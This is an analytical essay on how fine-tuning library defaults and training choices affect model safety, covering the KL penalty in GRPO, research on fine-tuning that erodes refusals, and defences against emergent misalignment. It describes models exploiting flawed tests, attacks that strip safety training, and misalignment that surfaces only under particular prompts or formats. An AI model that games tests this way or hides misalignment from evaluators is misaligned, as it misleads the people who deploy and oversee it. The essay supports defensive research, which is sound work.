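A TRL script can be very short. The example in Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the manual page for a popular training method, names only a model, a dataset of maths problems and a function that rewards correct answers. The library fills in more than a hundred other settings. Many people inherit those choices, some without knowing it. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026) reports 3 million downloads a month and explains that other tools, including Unsloth and Axolotl, build directly on TRL's code, so a "shifted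 default" in TRL became "someone else's incident".

### The defaults of three libraries

The table compares TRL with verl, a library for large-scale reinforcement learning, and Unsloth, which is popular with people who train on a single graphics card. Its entries come from the libraries' own guides, including verl's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* and Unsloth's *Advanced Reinforcement Learning Documentation*. All the settings are for GRPO, the method in TRL's example.

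| | TRL | verl | Unsloth |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Off (β = 0) | Off, but the guide asks GRPO users to switch it on (β is then 0.001) | Off (β = 0) |
| Safety data | None; the library trains on the developer's dataset only | None in the guide | None in the guide |
| Safety evaluation after training | None | None in the guide | None in the guide |
| System prompt or chat template | The model's own template, with no added system prompt | Not covered in the guide | Not covered in the guide |
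| Warnings | Planned ones cover memory use, rewards and clipping | None in the guide | One against a KL penalty, for a method called DAPO |

TRL can evaluate a model during training, but this is off by default. If a developer turns it on, TRL scores the model on held-out prompts with the same reward functions it uses for training. If those functions check only whether algebra answers are correct, the evaluation won't detect that a homework helper has also learned to answer dangerous questions.

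A chat template is the pattern that marks where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. It may also include a system prompt, a standing instruction such as "refuse harmful requests". TRL uses the template that comes with the model. Anyone who wants a safety instruction has to write it into the data.

These libraries protect their users mostly from failed training runs. TRL often uses one program to generate answers quickly and another to update the model, and tiny numerical differences between the two can make training unstable. TRL corrects for these differences by default when a developer uses the fast program. Its developers also plan automatic warnings, and their examples are unused memory, rewards that hardly vary and updates that are too large. They also hope to detect a model that is "drifting off-distribution" or exploiting its reward, which would be much closer to a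 safety warning.

verl's request to switch on the KL penalty is a one-line hardening guide, and a developer who misses it trains without the penalty.

### What the KL penalty does

GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose researchers used it to train a model in mathematics. For each question, the model writes a group of answers (eight by default in TRL), and a reward function scores them. Each answer then gets an advantage, which measures how it did compared with the rest of its group:

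A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the reward for answer i, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. If half the answers earn 1 and the other half 0.5, their advantages are roughly +1 and −1. Training adjusts the model to reduce this loss:

L = −(1/N) Σ_i Σ_t [ρ_{i,t} A_i − β D_{i,t}]

The sums cover every token t (a word or piece of a word) in every answer i, and N is the total number of tokens. The ratio ρ is the probability the model now gives a token, divided by the probability it gave that token when it wrote the answer. Raising ρ for the tokens of a good answer reduces the loss, so training makes the model more likely to write such answers. A bad answer has a negative advantage, so training makes the model less likely to write answers like it.

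The last term is the KL penalty. It uses a reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before training, and compares the two on each token:

D = π_ref/π − log(π_ref/π) − 1

π is the current model's probability for the token and π_ref is the reference model's. D is zero if the two are equal and positive otherwise. If the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.5 and training has cut this to 0.25, D is 2 − 0.69 − 1, or about 0.31. The average of D over the current model's own answers estimates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The weight β sets how much reward the model must gain to offset the penalty for a given amount of movement, and when β is zero there is no penalty.

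GRPO also uses clipping to limit how much the model changes. Clipping removes the incentive to push ρ outside a narrow range, 0.8 to 1.2 in TRL. But it compares the model with its own recent version, so many small steps can still take the model far from its starting point. Under TRL's defaults, clipping is on but doesn't limit even the individual steps, because the library makes only one update with each batch of answers. ρ equals 1 at that update, and it could only leave the range in a later update on the same batch.

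### From 0.04 to zero

The KL penalty used to be on by default. In Hugging Face's manual for version 0.14.0, from early 2025, β defaults to 0.04 and the library always logs the KL divergence. In a forum thread, *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero*, a user was worried because the loss stayed near zero. Someone replied by multiplying the final KL divergence, about 0.00055, by the default β of 0.04, and got almost exactly the reported loss. The advantages in a group average out to zero, so the penalty made up nearly all of the reported loss. The model was learning despite the near-zero loss, and it had hardly moved from the reference.

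The first step towards the new default was a change to save memory. In February 2025, the contributor ingambe (2025) proposed in *GRPO* that TRL should not load the reference model when a developer had set β to zero, since the model would not be used. The maintainer qgallouedec asked for evidence that training without the penalty gave good results. After ingambe showed a run in which the reward rose, qgallouedec replied that this was to be expected, and that the penalty keeps the model near its starting point, "ensuring stability, safety, and generalization". He suggested reading the model's answers and doing a long run on real data.

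The contributor saw some use in the penalty but argued that other limits on training could partly replace it. One was gradient clipping, which caps the size of each update. Both test runs used a very small model, and one lasted 15 minutes. They capped gradients at 0.2 and 0.1, whereas TRL's current default cap is 1.0. A developer who changes nothing therefore trains without the penalty and without the tighter cap that ingambe offered as a substitute. Another maintainer approved the change, noting that it could suit cases with too little training data for the model to change much. TRL adopted it on 18 February.

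In April 2025, just after version 0.16.1, β still defaulted to 0.04. Hugging Face's manual from that month described the penalty as part of the standard objective and didn't mention leaving it out. The manual for version 0.22.1, released later that year, lists β as zero, so the default changed sometime between the two.

The manual's reasons are that several studies had found GRPO training works without the penalty and that leaving it out had become common practice. It also mentions the saving in memory and time. A model with 7 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes, and a reference copy takes up another 14, which can decide whether a job fits on one graphics card. This argument is weaker for people who use LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that uses fewer resources by freezing the original weights and training a small set of added ones. TRL can then switch off the added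 weights to recover the reference model, so the penalty adds time but needs hardly any extra memory.

The evidence for the first reason covers fewer cases than the default does. Open-Reasoner-Zero, one of the studies Hugging Face cites, trained a base model, which is a model that has only been pretrained. Another, on "R1-Zero-like" training, concerns the same approach. A base model has learned few refusals to lose, and these studies measured success mainly by math scores. TRL's own example starts from an "Instruct" model, which has already been through post-training. The manual's note on the default doesn't discuss whether the penalty helps such a model keep its earlier training.

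Published recipes also use different values of β. Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, which lists the settings needed to reproduce well-known results, sets β to 0.001 for DeepSeek-R1 and INTELLECT-2, and to zero for DAPO, Dr. GRPO and GSPO. EasyDeL, a smaller library, still defaults to 0.04. NVIDIA's *An In-depth Walkthrough of GRPO in NeMo RL* describes a different approach, in which the library's example script loads a configuration written for maths problems if the developer doesn't name one. The intended task is at least clear, though somebody training a customer-service model could easily keep this default.

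Unsloth now discourages developers who use DAPO from applying the KL penalty. Until November 2025, it forced the penalty's weight, β, to zero, whatever value they had chosen. *Do not force set beta to 0 for DAPO* (Datta0, 2025) restored their choice and added a message. In the sample output, a developer who has set β to 0.7 sees a warning that the DAPO paper recommends zero. People tend to read a default as advice, and here the advice is explicit. It may well be good advice for teaching a base model mathematics, but a developer trying to preserve a model's refusals would see the same message.

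The new default also stops TRL from logging the KL divergence, because TRL needs the reference model to calculate it and loads that model only if β isn't zero. A developer who keeps the default therefore has no limit on drift and no measurement of it. Setting β to a tiny value, such as 0.000001, restores the measurement while adding practically no KL penalty, but it requires loading the reference model.

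### A penalty can be on and do nothing

A made-up example gives a rough idea of how much protection people lost when β went from 0.04 to zero. It is simplified to have only two possible answers and training that runs until nothing more can be gained.

Suppose a model has to write code that passes some tests. Before training, it writes an honest solution with probability 0.9. With probability 0.1 it uses an exploit, such as detecting the tests and printing the expected output. The tests are flawed, so the honest solution earns 0.5 on average and the exploit earns 1. Training looks for the probabilities π(y) that maximise the average reward minus β times the KL divergence:

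Σ_y π(y) r(y) − β Σ_y π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

Setting the derivative to zero, with the condition that the probabilities add up to one, gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

So the trained model starts from its old habits and multiplies each one by a factor that grows with the reward. The exploit earns 0.5 more than the honest answer, which makes the odds of exploit to honest answer

(0.1/0.9) · exp(0.5/β)

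With β at 0.5, the exponential is about 2.7, the odds of the exploit are 0.30, and its probability rises from 0.10 to 0.23. With β at 0.1, the exponential is about 148 and the probability is 0.94. At TRL's old default of 0.04, the exponential is about 268,000 and the model uses the exploit in all but about 3 cases in 100,000. The two answers are equally likely when β is about 0.23, nearly six times the old default.

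In this example, a developer who set the penalty to 0.04 would end up with practically the same cheating model as one who used no penalty. An audit that checked only whether the penalty was on would miss this. The actual GRPO calculation makes the penalty even weaker, because it divides rewards by their spread within the group, which here widens the reward gap between the two answers from 0.5 to about 2 or more.

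The old default gave more protection against behaviour that the model hardly ever showed before training. If the exploit had started at one in a million instead of one in ten, a β of 0.04 would have limited it to about 21%. At one in a billion, it would have stayed below 0.03%. With β at 0.001, the value in the DeepSeek-R1 recipe, the exponential has more than 200 digits and the starting probability makes no practical difference. The tiny divergence in the forum thread suggests that real training stops long before these end points, so the model may never find the exploit in a short run. Stopping early provides that protection, so training for longer removes it.

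A large β also limits improvement. Suppose the answer that started at 0.1 was an unusual but correct proof. With β at 0.5, the model would still give it only 23% of the time, because the penalty applies to all changes, good or bad. Developers who teach a model to reason at length need it to change a lot. DAPO dropped the penalty for this reason, which is a strong one for that kind of training.

It may be easier to set a default for the distance than for β. Early work on RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, did this. As RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* explains, the researchers picked a target for the KL divergence and let a simple controller adjust β:

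e = clip((KL − target)/target, −0.2, 0.2)

β_new = β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

If the model is twice the target distance from the reference, the error e is capped at 0.2 and β rises by 2%. β keeps rising at each step, doubling after about 35 steps, until the penalty pulls the model back. If the model is too close to the reference, β falls. The developer would still need a sensible target, which also depends on the task. But a limit on distance means much the same thing whatever the scale of the rewards, while the effect of a fixed β depends on that scale.

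### Does the penalty protect anything in practice?

Kaczér and colleagues directly compared a KL penalty with other defences in supervised fine-tuning on narrow sets of bad examples. The evidence in reinforcement learning is more scattered.

Training may be less stable without a KL penalty. In late February 2025, a TRL user reported that gradients had exploded in runs with β, the penalty's weight, at zero, and that setting it to 0.001 was enough to prevent this. One user's experience is weak evidence, and other runs do well without the penalty. RLHF Book shows a run on a 7-billion-parameter base model with β at zero, in which the reward climbed over about a million attempts while the KL divergence rose and then fluctuated. The lecture calls this a healthy shape. It was visible only because somebody had logged the divergence, even though the run didn't penalise it.

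Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) tested protection against a flawed reward more directly in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model to stand in for human judgement and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then trained a language model against a smaller one and scored it with the large one. As the language model moved away from its starting point, its score from the large reward model rose and then fell, because it was exploiting the smaller one's mistakes. A KL penalty made the language model settle sooner but did not improve that score at any given distance from the starting point. In their setup the penalty worked much like stopping training early, though they warned that this result could depend on the other settings.

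Gao and colleagues' finding weakens the case for the penalty itself, because a developer who stopped training at the right moment would do just as well. But the developer would need to know when to stop, and TRL doesn't show the distance by default. The finding is therefore a better argument for keeping the measurement than for keeping any particular β.

Theoretical results are also mixed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines when a KL penalty can compensate for errors in the reward. If very large errors are rare enough, a model can become more useful under the penalty. If they are more common, some models can earn enormous reward while staying close to the reference model and being no more useful than it. Very large errors seemed to be rare enough in the reward models the paper tested. A program that checks whether tests pass has different errors, and a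 single exploit that always works is closer to the two-answer example.

Reinforcement learning may also need less constraint than other kinds of training. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that models forget older skills roughly in proportion to how far training shifts their outputs on the new task, as measured by KL divergence. Reinforcement learning tended to cause a smaller shift than supervised fine-tuning because the model learns from answers it already gives. Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, trained models on tasks with checkable answers and reported that safety held steady or improved on five adversarial benchmarks. These results make TRL's default look less risky for maths and code with sound rewards. However, Cho and colleagues' theoretical argument depends on a KL constraint, so it can't justify removing one.

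With a bad enough reward, the same method removes safety training very efficiently. In *GRP-Obliteration* (2026), Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft used GRPO to reward a model for complying with one fairly mild request, for a fake news article. After this training, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b complied with 93% of the harmful requests in a standard test, up from 13%. The researchers did this on purpose, but an ordinary developer whose reward function happens to favour compliance, for instance by scoring refusals as zero, would be pushing the model in the same direction.

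The evidence doesn't support restoring 0.04 as the default for everyone. It was probably too weak to stop a common exploit, and a value strong enough to stop it would hinder many legitimate jobs. Losing the measurement is harder to justify, especially for LoRA users, who could have it for little extra memory.

### Harmless data can weaken refusals

Most fine-tuning, like the hospital's on its discharge letters, is supervised. The model learns to imitate examples, and there is no reward. Ordinary supervised training also uses no reference model, so even the old GRPO default would not have applied.

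Qi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* that fine-tuning can make a model refuse fewer harmful requests even if every training example is harmless. They fine-tuned two chat models on Alpaca and Dolly, public collections of everyday requests with helpful answers, then asked them hundreds of harmful questions and had GPT-4 judge the replies. After training on Alpaca, the share of clearly harmful replies rose from about 5% to over 30% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from under 1% to about 16% for Llama 2. Both models are old, and the sizes of these effects don't carry over to current ones.

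One likely reason is that such datasets contain thousands of examples of doing what the user asks and hardly any refusals, so the model learns to comply in addition to learning whatever the developer meant to teach.

Later work has made it harder to rely on checking the training data. Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Attack via Overfitting*, broke the refusals of ten language models with only ten harmless questions each. They first trained each model to refuse all ten questions until it overfit, then trained it to answer them normally. The model then stopped refusing in general, even when requests were harmful. This was a deliberate attack that no hospital would carry out by accident. But a filter that looks for harmful examples in the training file would find nothing, so only a test of the finished model could catch it.

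*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, by Fraser and colleagues (2025), reports that safety scores after fine-tuning varied widely with changes to the setup that should hardly have mattered. A library that ran one short test by default could therefore pass a model that would fail on a second attempt. The library would need to repeat the test and report a range of scores, which would take every user more time and compute.

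The choice of chat template matters too. Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, found that models kept more of their refusals when developers trained them without a safety prompt and added one only when people used the model. Using the same prompt throughout is tidier but preserved fewer refusals. A library could, by default, train on the plain template and save the model with the safety prompt attached. This would add almost no computing time, though developers would have to know that the prompt was there.

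### NVIDIA's safety recipe

NVIDIA offers a way to repair a model's safety and check the result, which it calls a safety recipe. It is a sequence of steps for companies that want to build on a freely downloadable model:

1. Test the original model. Two sets of prompts check for harmful content, each with a second model as judge, and a scanner called garak tries known attacks, such as prompts that talk a model out of its rules.
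2. Train the model further on safety data, using supervised examples and reinforcement learning. The model being trained, or a close relative, writes the responses itself, so the data stay close to its normal way of answering.
3. Repeat the safety tests, and test the model's accuracy on its ordinary tasks as well.
4. If the results meet the company's thresholds, deploy the model and put guardrails around it for harmful content, off-topic requests and attempts to bypass its rules.

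NVIDIA reports that its content-safety score rose from 88% to 94%, halving the failures, and its security score rose from 56% to 63%, with no measurable loss of accuracy in either case. The security score is harder to interpret because it is the share of garak's attacks on which the model did better than average, and a model can beat a low average and still do badly. Even by this measure, the model was at or below average on more than a third of the attacks. NVIDIA ran these tests itself, on its own recipe and only one model. The results suggest that the training step's alignment tax, measured as lost accuracy, can be small, although the computing time still costs money.

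The recipe comes as a notebook, a document that mixes instructions with runnable code. Developers can download it or launch it in the cloud. Like any hardening guide, it helps only the people who look for it. A developer who follows NVIDIA's walkthrough for GRPO starts with the maths configuration instead.

The tests would be the easiest steps to run automatically with every job, since they don't change the model. Making the extra training automatic is harder because the library would be changing the model in ways the developer hadn't asked for, with a mixture of data that NVIDIA expects each company to choose for its own policies.

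## Can a defence against the side effects of fine-tuning be left on for everyone?

Besides weakening refusals, fine-tuning can cause emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on thousands of programming requests answered with insecure code. Nobody in the examples had asked for insecure code, and the answers gave no warning about it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Unlike a model that has only lost its refusals, an emergently misaligned model can do harm in reply to an innocent question.

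Betley's team also trained some models on secure code, and others on the same insecure code but with requests that gave a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither group became broadly misaligned in the original tests, so the insecure code alone doesn't explain the effect. One common explanation is that training moves the model towards the kind of character who would secretly hand over insecure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the cause as still contested.

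Researchers also disagree about how common the effect is. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, twice each with different random seeds. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned both times, and three others did so once. They add that the original rate of 20% misaligned answers came from eight questions that Betley's team had picked because the answers were interesting. The rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

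Insecure code is a weak trigger for misalignment in small models, though, and bad advice is a much stronger one. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its share of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Steering the finished model towards honesty only reduced this to 21–24%, which is a reason to prevent the problem during training instead of repairing it later.

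A customer of a fine-tuning service could cause emergent misalignment by accident, since researchers have produced it even with examples of unpopular taste in art. According to *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, most well-meaning developers probably don't know that fine-tuning can make their model less safe. Developers who don't know about the risk won't switch on a defence against it, so the service would have to apply one to every job.

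### Five defences that a service could apply

*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) compared five such defences. None of them requires the service to know whether a customer's data are harmful.

**KL penalty.** The service adds the penalty that GRPO can use to ordinary supervised training. Kaczér and colleagues gave it a weight of 0.1.

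The **feature-distance penalty**, known as LDIFS, limits how much fine-tuning changes a model's activations, which are the numbers each layer produces as the model processes text. The penalty grows with the squared distance between the original model's activations and those of the model in training. The KL penalty instead limits changes in the model's output.

**Persona vectors.** The service first asks the original model a set of questions under a system prompt that tells it to be evil, then repeats them under a helpful prompt. It averages the activations h at one layer for each set of answers and subtracts:

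e = mean(h_evil) − mean(h_helpful)

The result, e, is a direction inside the model that corresponds roughly to an evil character. During fine-tuning, the service adds a multiple of it to the activations at that layer:

h′ = h + αe

Bad examples change a model's weights because the change makes those examples more likely. If the added vector already makes them likely, training is less likely to build the evil character into the weights. The service removes the vector when training ends. Kaczér and colleagues set the vector's strength, α, to 5.

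**Inoculation prompting** applies the same idea through a system prompt. The service puts "You are an evil, malicious assistant" in front of every training example and leaves it out when people use the model. Since the prompt accounts for the bad answers, training should have less effect on how the model behaves when the prompt is absent.

**Mixing in safety data.** The service adds examples of harmless requests with helpful answers throughout the customer's file. Kaczér and colleagues took their examples from WildGuardMix, a public collection, and in the main comparison these made the file 5% larger.

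Many harmless examples do little to counter misalignment, because a misaligned model would give much the same answer. A method that Kaczér and colleagues developed picks out the useful ones. They deliberately trained several misaligned models on other harmful datasets, then measured how well each model predicted every candidate answer. The measure, L, is the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens, and e^L is the answer's perplexity. Each candidate gets the score

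s = (L_mis − L_al) / (L_al + ε)

L_mis is the average loss for the misaligned models, and L_al is the loss for the aligned one. The small constant ε keeps short answers with almost no loss from dominating the ranking. Ignoring ε, an answer with L_al of 0.8 and L_mis of 1.2 scores 0.5. If L_mis were 0.84, it would score only 0.05, because the answer would be about equally likely under both kinds of model.

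The service adds the examples with the highest scores. Many of these were refusals, which made the trained model's answers to general questions less coherent. The researchers therefore dropped any answer with a word such as "sorry" or "cannot" in its first ten words.

### How the defences performed

Kaczér and colleagues ran their main tests on the 7-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They fine-tuned each version on four harmful datasets, one of insecure code and one each of subtly bad legal, medical and security advice. They used 5,400 of the 6,000 examples in each dataset for training.

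They then asked the models 24 open-ended questions on general subjects. GPT-4o-mini scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Without a defence, the 7-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 4% of the time after training on insecure code, and 20 to 26% of the time after training on bad advice. The original model's rate was 0.08%.

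To see how much the defences would hinder honest customers, the researchers also trained models on three harmless tasks. The first was arithmetic in which the operators swap meanings, so that 4 + 2 might equal 8. The second was answering questions about passages in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The third was school mathematics, taught to a 3-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning.

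The first two columns of numbers give the average reduction in general misalignment over the four harmful datasets. Kaczér and colleagues report 94.3% and 96.6% for the 7-billion-parameter model, and the other averages are calculated from their results for each dataset. The remaining columns give scores on the harmless tasks.

| Defence | Reduction, 7B model | Reduction, 32B model | Swapped arithmetic | Faroese | Maths by reinforcement learning |
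|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 30–38% | 41.6% | 91% |
| KL penalty | 91.5% | 92.9% | 0–1% | 44.6% | 88% |
| Feature-distance penalty | 2.0% | not reported | 29–38% | 39.5% | not reported |
| Persona vector | 96.6% | 98.4% | 32–39% | 48.8% | 38% |
| Inoculation prompt | 42.4% | 79.6% | 34–38% | 43.0% | 91% |
| Random safety data, 5% | 87.2% | 81.8% | 29–38% | 40.9% | 91% |
| Selected safety data, 5% | 94.3% | 86.5% | 33–38% | 40.3% | not reported |

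With the KL penalty, the model did no better at swapped arithmetic than it had before fine-tuning. It scored 48% on arithmetic with the usual meanings, the best result of any method. The penalty discourages answers that the original model would hardly ever give, and in swapped arithmetic those are the correct answers. In the Faroese task, the model had to find the answer in a passage, which it may already have known how to do in other languages. Real customers rarely need to change what arithmetic symbols mean, and Kaczér and colleagues leave open how many real tasks the penalty would damage. But some companies fine-tune a model to replace a behaviour it has already learned, for example to make it use their own codes instead of standard ones.

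The persona vector did no harm in supervised training, and it helped with Faroese. Repeating that test with five seeds gave the same improvement, from about 41% to 49%, though the reason is uncertain. In reinforcement learning, the same vector cut accuracy on mathematics to 38%, below the 66% the model scored before training. This is probably because the model has to write its own attempts while the vector distorts its activations, so it earns little reward for good work. With the vector at a fifth of the strength, the model still learned nothing on average.

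Safety data did not noticeably interfere with any harmless task. But the reinforcement-learning test used randomly chosen safety data, so nobody has yet shown that the selected data are equally harmless there. That test also measured only whether the model learned mathematics, so it can't show whether any of the defences would prevent emergent misalignment caused by a bad reward.

### What the best method leaves in place

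Kaczér and colleagues also tested models on the subject of each harmful dataset. After training on bad medical advice, the 7-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers to 51.7% of medical questions, compared with 52.4% when selected safety data was added. The defence kept the harm from spreading to other subjects but did not make the model's medical answers any safer.

The researchers count this in the method's favour, since a defence that blocks one narrow lesson may block useful ones too. That is a reasonable way to test whether a method interferes with learning, but a provider would still need another way to deal with the medical advice, such as checking the training file or the finished model. In a 32-billion-parameter model, the persona vector reduced misaligned medical answers from 64% to 3%. That is good for patients, but it also shows how strongly the vector can stop a model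 from learning what is in its training data.

### How far to trust the percentages

The researchers chose the strength of each defence partly by looking at how the 7-billion-parameter model performed on these same four datasets, so the results for that model somewhat overstate how well the defences work. The larger model is a fairer test because they didn't retune the settings for it. Selected safety data did worse there, with a reduction of 86.5%, while the persona vector and the KL penalty remained effective. Raising the selected data from 5% to 20% brought the reduction to about 96%.

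Most of the scores come from single training runs. The legal dataset gives an idea of the variation, because the study reports both 2.2% and 3.0% misaligned answers for the 7-billion-parameter model with the same KL weight. A difference of that size doesn't matter when the undefended model is at 25%, but it means we can't tell from scores of 94.3% and 96.6% which of the two methods is better.

An incoherent answer can't count as misaligned, so a defence could appear to work by making the model incoherent. After training on insecure code with a weak persona vector (strength 1), only 0.7% of answers were misaligned, but 55% were incoherent. The settings in the table avoid this problem, and selected safety data left the model more coherent on average than no defence did.

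When Kaczér and colleagues rescored some of the answers with GPT-4o, the scores changed but the ranking of methods stayed the same. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites work in which the measured rate changed substantially when researchers gave identical answers to a different judge or moved the threshold. The comparison between methods is therefore more reliable than any single rate.

### Four conditions for a default

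A method that works well for an expert who chose it may still be unsuitable as a default. Software security suggests four conditions.

A default should add little computation, and all five methods meet that requirement. Computing a persona vector takes less than one GPU-hour (one graphics processor running for an hour), and the service does it once per model. Mixing in 5% more data adds about 5% to training. Kaczér and colleagues estimate that scoring the safety data adds 0.7 GPU-hours to 100 fine-tuning jobs that take about 80 GPU-hours in total. Their estimate leaves out training the three misaligned models needed for the scores, which would take about 2.4 GPU-hours at the same rate and also only has to be done once.

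A default defence must also leave legitimate tasks intact. The KL penalty fails on swapped arithmetic, and the persona vector fails in reinforcement learning. A service knows which kind of training a customer has ordered, so it could limit the persona vector to supervised jobs. It can't as easily tell which customers the KL penalty would hurt.

Users don't tune a default, so one setting has to suit most models and datasets. The KL penalty's weight has to be set carefully. At about a third of the chosen weight, the penalty reduced general misalignment from the three advice datasets by only 27 to 48%. At three times the weight, the model hardly learned from the medical data. The amount of safety data needs less precision, because a service that is unsure how much to use can add more. Increasing selected examples from 5% to 50% improved protection without a consistent loss of coherence or learning,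 though it would raise the cost of training by half.

The last condition is that someone notices when the default fails. If a defence ruins a task, the customer sees poor results and may complain, like the accountant locked out of the payroll file, though they may not guess that the defence caused the problem. If a defence fails to prevent misalignment, the customer sees no such sign, because the model still performs the task.

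### Misalignment that ordinary tests miss

Dubiński and colleagues found that some defences can make this last problem worse. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations and asked it Betley's questions. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture, fewer than 0.4% of the answers were misaligned. When they added a system prompt asking the model to format its answer as Python code, the rate rose to 25%, and for GPT-4.1 it was 43%. The questions still had nothing to do with programming, but the format alone resembled the bad training examples closely enough to bring the behaviour back.

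They call this conditional misalignment. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes that included poison, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model behaved well when a user said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user said they were bored on a fishing trip.

Dubiński and colleagues note that these results bear on the best method in Kaczér and colleagues' comparison, which also mixes good data with bad. But they used different models and unselected conversations, so they haven't shown that selected safety data have the same flaw. They also didn't test the KL penalty or persona vectors. Still, a rate of 1% on general questions is not enough to call a model safe.

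Inoculation prompting had the same weakness. After GPT-4.1 had learned to write insecure code under the "malicious, evil" prompt, it gave misaligned answers under harmless system prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". In a related experiment, researchers tried to keep a model from taking on the character of Hitler by inoculating it with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. The opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, could then make it identify as Hitler.

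Anthropic nevertheless uses inoculation prompting when it trains Claude, and has reported a 75 to 90% reduction in emergent misalignment from reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues think the difference may lie in Anthropic's training, where models write their own answers and reason before giving them. In the group's tests, training GPT-4.1 on its own answers instead of another model's lowered misalignment under the original inoculation prompt from 21.6% to 11.6%. With DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the training data lowered it from 18.4% to 3.1%. A fine-tuning customer's file usually contains answers that the model didn't write, without reasoning, so the method looks less suitable for these customers.

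Combining defences may help. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that inoculation prompting and mixing in examples in which a model reports on itself worked better together than either did alone. The combination also made misalignment less likely to return under system prompts related to the inoculation prompt.

A fine-tuning service has an advantage over an outside tester because it holds the training file. Dubiński and colleagues doubt that anyone could guess the right cues without knowing the bad data. The service could match its safety questions to the format and subject of the customer's examples. This would probably have caught the Python and fishing cases, but it would not have caught the strange effects of inoculation prompts, whose triggers sometimes shared only a few words with the original prompt.

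### Stopping early

Schreiber and Goldstein propose a defence that needs no extra data or penalty, which is to use the last copy of a model saved before it became misaligned. They saved copies of each model at regular points during training and tested them all. By step 8 of 40 in one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had acquired 93% of the skill it was learning, and it became misaligned only afterwards. In the seven training runs with emergent misalignment, the last safe copy had 93% of the skill on average, though two had only 75% and 87%.

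Early stopping is attractive as a default because it shortens training, but the safe stopping point varied from step 8 to step 36 between models. For Qwen3-235B, it was step 24 in one run and step 12 in another, with the same data. A service would have to test copies of the model from several steps in every job. Schreiber and Goldstein identified the safe copies by comparing them with a model trained on secure versions of the same tasks, but a service wouldn't have a clean version of its customer's file to train such a model on.

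Stopping early can also hide misalignment. Under adversarial prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one.

The table scores each method against the four conditions.

| Method | Cheap | Leaves tasks intact | One setting works widely | Failure gets noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Yes | No, blocks swapped arithmetic | No | Lost learning shows; hidden misalignment untested |
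| Feature-distance penalty | Yes | Yes | No setting worked | No |
| Persona vector | Yes | Not in reinforcement learning | Only within supervised training | Lost learning shows; hidden misalignment untested |
| Inoculation prompt | Yes | Yes, on the harmless tasks | No, weak on the smaller model | No, ordinary prompts can revive misalignment |
| Selected safety data | Yes | Yes, in supervised training | Mostly, with more data for larger models | No, if the result resembles other mixed data |
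| Early stopping | Saves training but needs repeated tests | Can lose up to a quarter of the skill | No | Only with tests throughout training |

Selected safety data come closest to meeting all four. A service could reasonably add them to every supervised fine-tuning job now, if it also tests the finished model with questions modelled on the customer's data. Without that test, the default could give customers a false sense of security, as PyTorch's safe mode did before anyone found its flaw.

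### What fine-tuning services apply now

The large providers describe checks before and after training, but their guides mention no defence during it. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* explains that the company tests every fine-tuned model in 13 categories, including hate, violence and instructions for self-harm. If too many answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment and tells the customer which category failed. This resembles the arrangement in which only a `TestedModel` can go online. The tests should catch a model that praises Nazis, but they have no category for deception or power-seeking, which are also typical of emergent misalignment. OpenAI advises customers to run their own tests too.

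On Azure, Microsoft's cloud, the service also screens the training file. According to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which covers GPT-4 and GPT-4o models, a job fails if the data contain too much violent, sexual or hateful material, or material about self-harm. After training, an automatic test holds simulated conversations with the model and checks them for the same kinds of harm. The customer pays nothing for a job that fails either check. Insecure code and subtly bad legal advice fall outside these four categories, so the file screen would probably let through most of the data that Kaczér and colleagues used.

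Customers can't change Azure's thresholds, which makes the default hard to weaken but also leaves customers no way around it. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, asked for help because the screen had rejected data containing violent examples that she needed to train a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories. Microsoft had already approved her organisation to modify the content filters on its deployed models, but that approval didn't cover training.

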